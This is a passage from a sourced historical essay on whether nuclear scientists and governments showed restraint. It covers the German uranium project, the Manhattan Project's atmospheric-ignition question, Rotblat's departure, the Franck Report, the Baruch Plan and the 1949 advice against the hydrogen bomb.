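Withholding papers also drew attention to the American work. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron, was training as an air force engineer after the German invasion. He noticed that American journals no longer carried new papers on nuclear physics and concluded, correctly, that the United States had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging him to restart Soviet nuclear research.

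The evidence for the influence of Flerov's letter is thin, although popular accounts such as Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* give it a large role. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. Rudolf Peierls, reviewing David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books in 1995, wrote that it was not clear that the letter by itself would have made a difference, because Soviet spies had also obtained the MAUD report.

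That report reached Moscow in October 1941. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Nuclear Museum, 2018), Holloway says nobody acted on it at first, partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a study of the uranium bomb on 28 September 1942. Holloway estimates that the project still employed no more than about 1,000 people in early 1945, so Flerov's deduction contributed at most to the early start of a small programme.

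Openness had helped the Soviet Union as well. In February 1941 the physicist V. A. Maslov proposed military work on uranium to the defence commissar, basing his case on recent research papers, most of them from abroad (Maslov 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*). Two other Soviet physicists used an article by Peierls to calculate that 10 kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. Peierls later recalled wondering whether to publish the article.

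Breit's committee could hardly have prevented Flerov's deduction. It let harmless papers through, but Smyth reports that war work soon absorbed most American physicists and almost no papers came in. The journals would have published few papers in the field even without censorship.

### Did the German physicists hold back on purpose?

In September 1939 the German army began assigning leading physicists, including Heisenberg, to its uranium project. They never came close to a bomb, and after the war some of them suggested that they had not wanted one. Robert Jungk's *Brighter than a Thousand Suns* (1956) popularized the idea that their consciences had kept the weapon from Hitler. Thomas Powers went further in *Heisenberg's War* (1993), arguing that Heisenberg knew how little uranium a bomb needed and hid this from the authorities. If Powers were right, this would be the most impressive known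 case of restraint by developers, because Heisenberg would have given up a decisive weapon during a war.

Heisenberg's own account was more cautious. He said a bomb was too large an undertaking for Germany in wartime, and that this had spared the physicists a moral decision. He also said he had visited Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941 to ask whether physicists should work on uranium at all during a war. Jungk printed part of a letter from Heisenberg about this visit, but left out a passage in which Heisenberg said he did not want to be understood as having resisted Hitler.

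Bohr read the extract in the Danish edition of Jungk's book and drafted several replies, which he never sent. His family released them in 2002. Bohr remembered Heisenberg saying that Germany would win, and giving him the firm impression that under Heisenberg's leadership Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons. He remembered no hint that Heisenberg was trying to prevent this. Bohr was writing at least fifteen years after the meeting, so his memory doesn't settle the matter either.

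Documents from before the outcome are more useful, and they count heavily against Powers's theory that Heisenberg was hiding the bomb from officials. In February 1942 Heisenberg told an audience of senior officials that pure uranium-235 would be an enormously powerful explosive, and that a reactor could produce a second explosive, the element now called plutonium. The Army's review that month estimated that a bomb would need roughly 10 to 100 kilograms of material. Powers's theory seems to fail because, if it were true, Heisenberg should not have been telling officials about the bomb.

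In the Farm Hall recordings of August 1945, Heisenberg at first doesn't believe the news of Hiroshima. He then estimates that a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235, and a week later he gives his colleagues a much better explanation. Powers takes this quick recovery as a sign that Heisenberg had known the answer all along, while critics think his confusion on the first night shows that he had never worked it out. Holloway mentions the intermediate possibility that Heisenberg was not eager to build a bomb and so never tried to find out what one required. Heisenberg also told the others that at the bottom of his heart he had been glad to be working on a reactor and not a bomb. That may well have been true, but he said it after he knew how the war had ended, and it doesn't show that he held back.

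A simpler explanation for the decision not to attempt a crash programme is that the Army judged the work would not affect the war soon enough. In December 1941 the German advance stalled outside Moscow and the United States entered the war. Army Ordnance then declared that it could justify uranium research only if an application was certain in the foreseeable future. After the February review, the Army handed the work to the civilian education ministry. In June Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked Heisenberg what he needed. Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer concluded the physicists weren't serious. Heisenberg may have asked for so little out of reluctance, but he also had good reason to fear promising Hitler's government a bomb and then failing to deliver it.

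The historian Mark Walker, who studied the project's own reports for *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989), found neither sabotage nor a decisive blunder. Officials concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time, and the physicists agreed and continued laboratory-scale research. Jungk came to accept much of this, and in a foreword to the German edition of Walker's book he regretted having helped spread the myth of the physicists' passive resistance.

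German physicists knew what uranium could do, and Harteck had written to the War Office about it before the war began. No document from before Hiroshima shows any of them refusing to build a bomb when he could have built one. They seem to have lacked the fear of an enemy bomb that drove Szilard, Frisch and Peierls. Their astonishment at Farm Hall suggests they had assumed nobody else was ahead of them, in which case they had no reason to hurry.

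## The Manhattan Project, 1942–1945

In the summer of 1942 the US Army began to take over the American effort to build an atomic bomb, soon named the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves ran it. Arthur Compton directed the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where Fermi built his reactor, and from 1943 Robert Oppenheimer led the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed the bombs. Ord estimates that the project employed about one in every thousand Americans at its peak.

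Many of the scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. They had a strong reason to reconsider in 1942, when it seemed possible that the explosion would set fire to the atmosphere, and again in late 1944, when news came that Germany had no bomb.

### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In July 1942 Oppenheimer met a small group of theorists at Berkeley. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and Robert Serber among them. A year earlier Fermi had suggested to Teller that a fission bomb might be hot enough to start *fusion* in heavy hydrogen. In fusion, light nuclei join together and release energy. While the group was studying a weapon that would use fusion, Teller noticed that the same heat might also start it in the surrounding air or sea, in which case a single test could kill everyone on Earth.

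Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they fuse. But both are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide at very high speed, which requires a very high temperature. A bomb would heat the air next to it. If some of the nitrogen there fused, the energy released would heat the neighbouring air, and its nitrogen might fuse too.

Hot air also loses energy through radiation. Its nuclei collide with electrons and pass energy to them, and the electrons radiate whenever a nucleus deflects them. Most of this radiation escapes because air is so transparent to it. The fire can therefore spread only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it to radiation. Physicists call the ratio of losses to gains the *safety factor*, and the fire goes out if this ratio is above 1.

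Oppenheimer took the idea that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere seriously enough to tell Compton, and several of the physicists checked it. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* cites a 1991 interview in which Bethe said they found it "incredibly impossible." He recalled that Teller had given the problem to Konopinski. The best-known version of the calculation is LA-602, a report that Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin finished in August 1946, a year after the first test. Its argument may therefore differ from the one the physicists relied on during the war.

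Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three assumed that the nuclei would react whenever they came into contact, which gave each one a target area of about 2 barns. They also assumed that every reaction would release 17.7 MeV, the energy released when two nitrogen nuclei fuse and eject a helium nucleus. (An MeV, or million electronvolts, is a unit for the energy of single particles.) They considered the hydrogen in steam rising from the ocean and concluded that it would add little.

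Even on these assumptions, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. But the safety factor shrank as the air got hotter, to only about two near 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees). Reaching that point would mean heating a ball of air about 57 metres in radius. On the report's figures, that would take the complete fission of roughly 1,500 tonnes of material even if all the energy went into the air, and the three physicists thought at most 1 per cent would. In a region that large, the escaping radiation would also pick up energy from the hot electrons through Compton scattering, which would cool the air faster.

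The report ends less confidently than it begins, conceding that the air might burn in some less simple way than the one it modelled. It adds that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres could contaminate the atmosphere enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe. It calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument is complex and has little experimental support.

Bethe (1946) was surer of the answer in his public explanation that March. He wrote that air or water beside a bomb would reach about a million degrees, while the centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million. Stars contain the same elements as air and water, yet their nuclear fuel lasts for millions or billions of years. They stay hot because their radiation escapes very slowly, whereas a small pocket of hot water would cool almost at once. Bethe still wanted a detailed new calculation before anyone tested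 an improved bomb.

The two accounts can be reconciled because the worrying safety factor of about two applies to air some 100,000 times hotter than Bethe expected a bomb to make it. At temperatures a bomb could produce, the margin was very large.

### Compton's "three in a million"

In 1959 the novelist Pearl S. Buck published an account of a conversation with Compton in *The American Weekly*. She quoted him as saying it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. She also reported, in her own words, that Compton would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower.

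AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* concludes that Compton probably did set this limit, because he never disputed the article before he died in 1962. The evidence is weak, because Buck was paraphrasing Compton's memory of events 17 years earlier, and neither AI Impacts nor Inside Science cites a wartime document that contains the number. In 1976 Bethe denied that there had ever been such a probability, writing, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

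The calculation itself is another reason for doubt, because it produces a ratio of energy lost to energy gained, not a probability. To get a probability, someone would have had to estimate the chance that the physics was wrong, and nobody could have estimated that to within a few parts in a million. The risk also landed just below the limit, which is suspicious. Compton may have used the number loosely to mean "negligible", or Buck may have misunderstood him.

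If the limit was real, it meant accepting about 7,000 expected deaths, a figure AI Impacts gets by multiplying the limit by the 2.3 billion people alive in 1945. Counting future generations raises that to at least 30 million. After some people worried in 1999 that a new particle collider might destroy the planet, the physicist Adrian Kent proposed a far stricter limit of one in a quadrillion per year, even without counting future generations. But Kent was weighing the risk against the benefits of a physics experiment, while Compton thought he was weighing it against a Nazi victory.

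Ord's main concern is that the physicists could have made a mistake. In 1954 Los Alamos tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, with a predicted yield of 5 megatons. The actual yield was three times that because the designers had assumed one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing. They had spent longer on that calculation than on the ignition problem and knew more about fusion by then. Ord therefore doubts that the chance of a major error in the wartime calculation was below 1 per cent.

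An error of a factor of three would not have changed Bethe's conclusion, which had a margin of many powers of ten. But the Bravo designers' mistake was to overlook a reaction, and Konopinski, Marvin and Teller admitted that they might have overlooked something too. In October 1945 Teller told Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because their conclusions in July had rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. He was trying to show that the hydrogen bomb was safe, so he had a motive to make the earlier test sound riskier. The physicists seem to have been right that a bomb would not ignite the air, and to have had good reasons for thinking so, but those reasons justified less certainty than Bethe later claimed.

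### Who was allowed to decide

Wartime secrecy prevented anyone outside the project from reviewing the calculation. The people checking it also wanted the bomb to work, which Ord thinks made them vulnerable to motivated reasoning. He argues that no single nation, let alone a handful of its scientists, should have decided for humanity that the checking had been thorough enough. Even within the secrecy rules, they could have asked one team to make the strongest case against going ahead and another to redo the calculation independently.

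Some officials heard about the risk. One of the scientists complained that it "somehow got into a document that went to Washington", where people kept noticing it and asking the scientists about it again. AI Impacts still thinks that only a relatively small number of scientists and officials made the decision, and the public learned of the risk only after the war. Before the Navy's 1946 bomb tests, which were to include an underwater explosion, the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that the argument for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, and he mainly worried that the public would turn against science if physicists appeared careless.

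Albert Speer recalled in his memoirs that Heisenberg could not say for certain whether a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" that the Earth might be turned into a glowing star. But the German army had already given up on building a bomb during the war for other reasons, so Speer's story doesn't show that fear of a runaway reaction stopped Germany from building one.

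The ignition episode passes only the first of the four tests. The American physicists knew of the danger and took it seriously, but they gave up only the time a few theorists spent calculating, and work on the bomb continued meanwhile. By the first bomb test, on 16 July 1945, the danger had become a joke, and Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would wipe out all life. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior adviser to the project, watched the test and briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire, because the flash lasted so much longer than he expected.

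Compton's remark about the Nazis does suggest one limit to racing. A developer who stops because of an ordinary danger lets a rival get the technology first, but no developer would gain by igniting the atmosphere. Compton had as strong a reason to hurry as any developer has had, and he claimed that he would still have stopped. He never had to act on that claim because the calculations indicated that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere.

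Stopping might not have been enough either, because, as Ord points out, a secret German test could have set off the same disaster. If the calculations had shown that a bomb would ignite the air, an American halt would have protected nobody unless the Germans found out too. Compton and Oppenheimer would have had to send the Germans their reasoning and persuade them it wasn't a trick.

### When the German rival disappeared

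The physicists knew very little about the German project, which made them more afraid of it. After Fermi's reactor started up in December 1942, some of them worried that Germany might have had one for years and might be storing radioactive material to poison Allied food. By the middle of 1943, according to Ord, leading scientists were working out which radioactive substances would make the best poison for the Allies' own use. They dropped the idea when further analysis suggested Germany was unlikely to try it. The German army had stopped pursuing a bomb about a year earlier.

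The project's leaders were already considering Japan as a target when its Military Policy Committee met on 5 May 1943. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) quotes the minutes, which record the general view that the best first target would be a concentration of Japanese ships, and that the Japanese would be less likely than the Germans to learn from a bomb that failed to go off. Several historians have concluded that nobody ever systematically considered using the bomb in Europe.

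According to the physicist Joseph Rotblat, it became clear "toward the end of 1944" that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. Neither this nor Germany's surrender on 8 May 1945 slowed the work. On 27 March 1945 the Under Secretary of War asked Groves whether anyone was becoming reluctant to use the bomb. Groves said he had heard no such rumours, and that backing out would ruin the reputations of everyone who had authorised the project. The two men agreed that defeating Germany would "remove the race element from the picture" but that the work still had to go on.

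### Rotblat's departure

Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, is the best-known scientist to have left the project for reasons of conscience. Holdren's *Retrospective*, an obituary in *Science*, calls him the only one. Rotblat first explained his reasons in public four decades later, in *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat 1985). The Nuclear Museum reproduces a passage from it as *Rotblat Account*.

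Rotblat had worked on the bomb so that Hitler could not use one without fear of retaliation. In March 1944 he heard Groves say over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then doing most of the fighting against Germany. Niels Bohr talked to him about the danger of a nuclear arms race after the war. Rotblat also reasoned that if the Americans were taking so long, the Germans could hardly be close to finishing. When he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave.

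The head of intelligence at Los Alamos then produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that the dates in it were false. He had to promise not to tell anyone why he was leaving, and the official reason was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944 and spent the rest of his career on medical physics.

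Because of this cover story, a historian who found only the wartime explanation would attribute his departure to family worries. He gave his own account in 1985, after many years of campaigning against nuclear weapons, so it needs some caution. But it fits the timing of his departure, which came within weeks of the news about Germany, when the project was close to success and staying would have been easier.

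Rotblat also tried to explain why his colleagues stayed. In conversations before he left and long afterwards, he most often heard that they had stayed out of curiosity. These scientists wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

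This is one man's report of other people's motives, and because he left, he may well have judged those who stayed too harshly. Richard Feynman, a young physicist at Los Alamos, gave a less deliberate reason. Byers recounts that near the end of his life Feynman told the BBC that in the rush to finish the bomb he had forgotten to think about why he had joined. His account also came decades after the events, but it is more believable because it is unflattering to him.

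### Bohr's appeals to Roosevelt and Churchill

In 1944 Bohr tried to persuade the American and British leaders to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before they used it, hoping that openness would make joint control of the weapon possible after the war. He did not ask anyone to stop building it. *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb* (Langosco, 2022) summarises Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis's study of what happened. Churchill was hostile from the start, and his meeting with Bohr achieved nothing. Roosevelt told Bohr that he agreed about approaching the Soviets and thought Churchill would come to agree too.

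A month later, in September 1944, the two leaders met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and signed an agreement to keep the project completely secret, continue developing nuclear weapons after the war, and put Bohr under surveillance. They wrote that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese". Einstein suggested that he and Bohr contact leading scientists in other countries themselves, but Bohr would not break the security rules.

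As Ord notes, Soviet spies were already obtaining the project's secrets, so Bohr's plan would have given away little that Stalin didn't have. It is unclear whether Stalin would have agreed to joint control. Bohr had a reputation and access to leaders that most scientists lack, but he still could not persuade them to try the plan.

### The Franck Report and the scientific panel

Most of the organised dissent came from Chicago. The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity* explains that by 1943 the main work had moved to other sites, and the scientists who remained in Chicago had time to think about what would follow. They held seminars and discussions despite Army orders to meet only in twos and threes, and some discussed not testing the bomb.

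In March 1945 Szilard wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt about the long-term danger the bomb posed to American cities, and Einstein wrote to ask the president to see Szilard. Roosevelt died on 12 April with Einstein's letter unopened on his desk. Szilard then took his memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be President Truman's secretary of state. Byrnes thought having the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable". In May Szilard also tried to persuade Oppenheimer that the United States should not use the bomb on Japanese cities, but Oppenheimer disagreed.

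The Interim Committee, a group of officials and science administrators led by Secretary of War Henry Stimson, advised Truman on the bomb. Its members were aware of the danger. Inkstick quotes Stimson's diary for 31 May, in which he recorded telling a meeting that the project "might even mean the doom of civilization". On 1 June the committee recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. Byers says historians believe that Truman met Byrnes later that day and made the decision.

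Compton had permission to tell his staff in Chicago that the committee existed. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), he told them what it had concluded, but Byers thinks he probably left out the recommendation to use the bomb immediately. Seven Chicago scientists wrote a reply, dated 11 June. Their chairman, James Franck, had served as a young officer in the German unit that released chlorine at Ypres, and came to regret it deeply.

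The Franck committee argued that the first bombs might not make Japan surrender, since ordinary bombing would already have burned its largest cities. It also argued that a surprise attack would start an arms race and wreck the chance of an international agreement, because other countries would not trust a nation that built such a weapon in secret, used it without warning and then proposed a ban. *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (von Hippel and Yoshida, 2016) quotes the committee's alternative, which was to explode a bomb on a desert or a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations. If Japan still refused to surrender, the United States could then use the bomb on it with the approval of the United Nations and the American public.

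Compton sent the report to Stimson on 12 June with a covering note that, in Byers's reading, was meant to blunt its effect. Stimson asked the Interim Committee's scientific panel, whose members were Compton, Fermi, Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, to respond. On 16 June the panel recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China that the bomb might soon be ready and inviting suggestions for cooperation. Its members wrote that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

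Franck's group wanted to show the bomb to the Allies to prepare for arms control, while the panel considered whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender. Von Hippel and Yoshida examine two possible demonstrations aimed at surrender. An explosion over Tokyo Bay at night would have been spectacular, but the fireball would have faded to a tenth of its peak brightness in about eight seconds and left no lasting evidence. A bomb on a forest near Tokyo would have flattened and burned trees across an area 3 kilometres wide. They think this might possibly have affected Japan's leaders as much as the destruction of two distant cities did.

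The panel's judgement about Japan was debatable but not unreasonable. An Allied invasion was due to begin on 1 November, and planners expected it to kill huge numbers of people. But the panel's members also had a large stake in the project's success. It is hard to say how much their advice mattered, because the committee they were advising had already reached the same conclusion.

### The petition and the Chicago poll

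In July Szilard wrote a petition to Truman about the moral responsibility of using the bomb. Gest, who signed it at Oak Ridge, the project's uranium plant in Tennessee, says it asked the president not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. According to Langosco's summary, there is a good chance that the petition never reached Truman. Szilard also wanted the petition to put a large number of the scientists on record as opposing the bomb's use on moral grounds.

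Compton also asked for a poll of the Chicago scientists. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, Daniels (1945) reported 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff he polled.

| What should the United States do? | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
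| Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but make no military use of it | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the weapon as secret as possible and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Daniels dated the poll to Thursday 18 July, but 18 July 1945 was a Wednesday. JF Ptak Science Books (2008) places the poll before the first test on 16 July.

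The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", is ambiguous because it could mean a warning shot at an isolated base or an attack on a real target. An official who wanted to use the bomb could therefore say that 61 per cent of the scientists supported military action in Japan, while an opponent could say that 85 per cent wanted something other than immediate full use. The poll clearly shows that only 13 per cent ruled out military use of the bomb in that war. Most of the scientists polled wanted to give Japan another chance to surrender first, and hardly any wanted to keep the bomb hidden.

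### Why the scientists' objections changed so little

The Franck Report, the petition and the poll all came after 1 June, when Truman had probably made up his mind. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. Burja and Lerangis conclude that to affect such a decision reliably, "you must yourself be the decision-maker". Langosco accepts only a weaker claim, that scientists need to understand the institutions they hope to influence. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because Szilard and Einstein had helped to get the government interested in uranium in 1939. Officials listened to scientists who offered them a weapon, but listened much less when some of the same people asked them not to use it.

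By then, the Chicago scientists had built the first reactor, designed the larger ones that made plutonium, and worked out how to extract it. They could still write to the government, but they had little work left to withhold as a bargaining tool. The scientists at Los Alamos could have withheld more, since they were still struggling to finish the bombs, but they were too busy for much debate.

Rotblat passes the first two of the four tests, because he knew the danger and gave up his place in the project. The third is less clear. He had considered the bomb dangerous all along but worked on it while he feared a German one, so only the German threat had changed when he left. Its disappearance can't fully explain his decision, since it disappeared for his colleagues too and they stayed. Most likely, the threat had outweighed his objections, and he acted on them once it was gone. He clearly fails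 the fourth test, because the project finished on schedule without him and he had promised not to share his reasons, so they could not persuade anyone else to leave.

The Franck committee and the petitioners pass the first test but not the second, because they asked the government to give something up. It did not, so their fear had no visible effect on how the United States used the bomb.

The fourth test would have been easier to pass in early 1945 than at any earlier point in the project. Germany had given up on building a bomb, Japan lacked the resources to make one, and the Soviet project was still small. If enough of the key people at Los Alamos had stopped, the first bomb could have come years later. Ord thinks some of the scientists might have quit if they had learned in 1942 that Germany had dropped its bomb programme. By the time they found out, they had nearly finished, and the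 war with Japan gave them another reason to continue.

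## International control and the hydrogen bomb, 1945–1955

During the war the U.S. government mostly ignored the atomic scientists' objections. After Hiroshima the scientists were famous, and for a few months senior officials were willing to listen to them. This led to the scientists' largest attempt at restraint, a plan for the United States to give up its atomic bombs, then the only ones in the world, and for an international body to run the dangerous parts of the atomic industry.

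### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The next month Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out an American position. The committee passed the job to five consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority. Oppenheimer was the only nuclear physicist among them. The consultants gave their answer on 16 March in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946).

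*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that inspection alone could not enforce a ban on bombs. If countries could mine uranium and run large reactors for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to work out whether each lawful plant was secretly being used for weapons. The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the dangerous operations. The Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium and run the mines, the refineries, the plants that separated uranium-235 and the reactors that made plutonium. It would also research atomic explosives, so that no government could know more about them than it did.

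Countries and companies could still operate research reactors and, later, power stations under licence. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, which the consultants wrongly believed nobody could easily use in a bomb. They made a better argument about detection, which was that if only the Authority could mine uranium, anyone else's uranium mine would be a violation, whatever its owner claimed the ore was for.

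The Authority would also have spread its plants among countries, so that no country would start far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. This was a real sacrifice for the United States to offer, because it would have lost its lead for good. But it would have kept working on atomic weapons until the Authority existed, and handed over its bombs only at the end.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet objections

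Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas and changed the proposal. The consultants had deliberately said nothing about enforcement or the veto. Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, told the UN commission on 14 June that violators must face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and that no country should be able to escape it by using its Security Council veto. He reasoned that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within a year, which left little time for debate. According to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, delegates soon complained in private that the veto clause was unrealistic.

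Removing the Security Council veto over penalties would also have been fairly pointless. The historian Waqar Zaidi and the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who studied the episode for lessons about later technologies, explain why in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). The only serious penalty for a great power that broke the treaty would have been war, and a veto couldn't have prevented that.

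The Soviet Union's stronger objection was to the order of the steps. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of uranium deposits, including Soviet ones, while the United States went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's own secretary of commerce, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, its uranium and the state of its research, and the Americans were asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Soviet officials also had reason to fear that inspectors would locate targets for American bombers. The physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any international authority to be American in practice.

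Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet alternative five days after Baruch's speech. Every country would renounce atomic weapons and destroy its stocks within three months, and the Security Council veto would remain. The United States would therefore have lost its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. In December 1946 the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union then blocked them with its veto in the Security Council.

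Some scholars blame the Baruch Plan's terms for its failure. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites the conclusion of Boudreaux and colleagues that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Moscow probably did see it that way, but fairer terms might not have helped. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that on 7 November 1946 his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked to add international inspection to the Soviet proposals because the Americans were attacking them for lacking it. Stalin approved two days later. The change looks more like an attempt to win the argument than a decision to let inspectors in. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

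The Soviet diplomat Arkady Sobolev privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. A former scientific adviser at the talks, writing in the IAEA Bulletin in 1986, was more hopeful. He compared a Soviet proposal of 1947 to the later Non-Proliferation Treaty and thought that a similar treaty in 1948 might have slowed the arms race considerably. Such a treaty would have required Stalin to stop a programme that was about a year from success.

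### Why American support was weak

At first the State Department, the atomic scientists and much of the public supported international control, and Truman was at least attracted to it. But Zaidi and Dafoe argue that several of its most powerful supporters never wanted it very much. Some thought negotiating would make them popular and that the Soviet Union would take the blame if the talks failed. Byrnes supported it partly to keep atomic policy inside his own department. Baruch and his associates preferred no deal to one with further concessions, because they expected the United States to dominate atomic weapons for decades anyway.

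The expectation of a long American lead owed a lot to General Groves. He usually said that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he believed the United States and its allies could control the world's supply of high-grade uranium. An arms race looks much less dangerous to someone who expects a twenty-year lead. Because the uranium programme was secret, few people could question his reasoning. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the government's senior science advisers, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American one.

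Support for the plan also weakened after Americans learned in February 1946 that Soviet spies had penetrated the atomic project. The public and officials became less willing to share anything. The scientists, the plan's most committed supporters, spent much of that year fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy at home. By mid-1946 the administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda. In 1947 Oppenheimer himself asked the American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

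Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan faced so many obstacles that removing one or two wouldn't have saved it. The most basic obstacle was that any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack. The United States offered concessions, but only after the Soviet Union had accepted conditions it was very unlikely to accept. Both countries continued their bomb programmes throughout the talks, so the plan fails the second of the four tests.

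### How a hydrogen bomb differs from a fission bomb

The Soviet test of 1949 started an argument in Washington about how to respond. Most proposals were for more and better atomic bombs, but Edward Teller and his allies wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which physicists called the Super.

A fission bomb has a practical upper limit. Enough uranium-235 or plutonium in one place will start a chain reaction by itself, so the designer has to keep the fuel spread out until the moment of firing, which gets harder as the amount grows. In 1952 the United States tested a very large fission bomb, code-named King, that released 500 kilotons of energy, equal to 500,000 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had released about 15 kilotons. Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, won't start reacting on its own no matter how much of it there is, so if a designer can find a way to ignite it, the bomb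 can be as large as an aircraft or ship can carry.

The hydrogen bomb design that physicists had in mind in 1949 used the heat of a fission bomb to ignite a mixture of deuterium and tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that fuses more easily. The burning mixture would then ignite the rest of the deuterium, but nobody knew whether this last step would work.

The hydrogen bomb's advocates and critics expected it to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an existing atomic bomb but to destroy only 20 to 100 times the area. The area grows more slowly than the energy because a blast spreads in three dimensions, while a city is roughly flat. The radius of damage grows with the cube root of the energy, so the area grows with the energy to the power of two-thirds. A thousand times the energy destroys 100 times the area, and a hundred times the energy destroys about 22 times. The same energy divided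 among many atomic bombs would destroy far more ground. A hydrogen bomb therefore made military sense mainly for destroying a huge area with a single bomb.

### The committee's advice of October 1949

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over from the Manhattan Project, asked its General Advisory Committee whether to go ahead. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, which included Conant, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, another Nobel laureate in physics. Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October, while the ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. Seaborg had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of such an effort but couldn't conclude that the country should refuse to make it.

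The eight supported other work on nuclear weapons. The General Advisory Committee (1949) recommended studying how to produce more uranium-235 and plutonium, intensifying work on battlefield atomic weapons, and testing "boosters", in which a small amount of fusion makes a fission bomb more efficient. But no member would endorse a high-priority programme to build the Super, and all hoped that "by one means or another" the world could avoid developing it.

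Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted an unconditional commitment not to develop the bomb. They wrote that the danger to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage. Using the bomb would mean deciding to kill a vast number of civilians, and the radioactivity from even a few might have global effects. To the objection that the Soviet Union might build one, they replied that an American programme wouldn't deter the Russians from starting their own, and that if the Russians ever used the weapon, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They also argued that by holding back, the country might set an example that limited "the totality of war".

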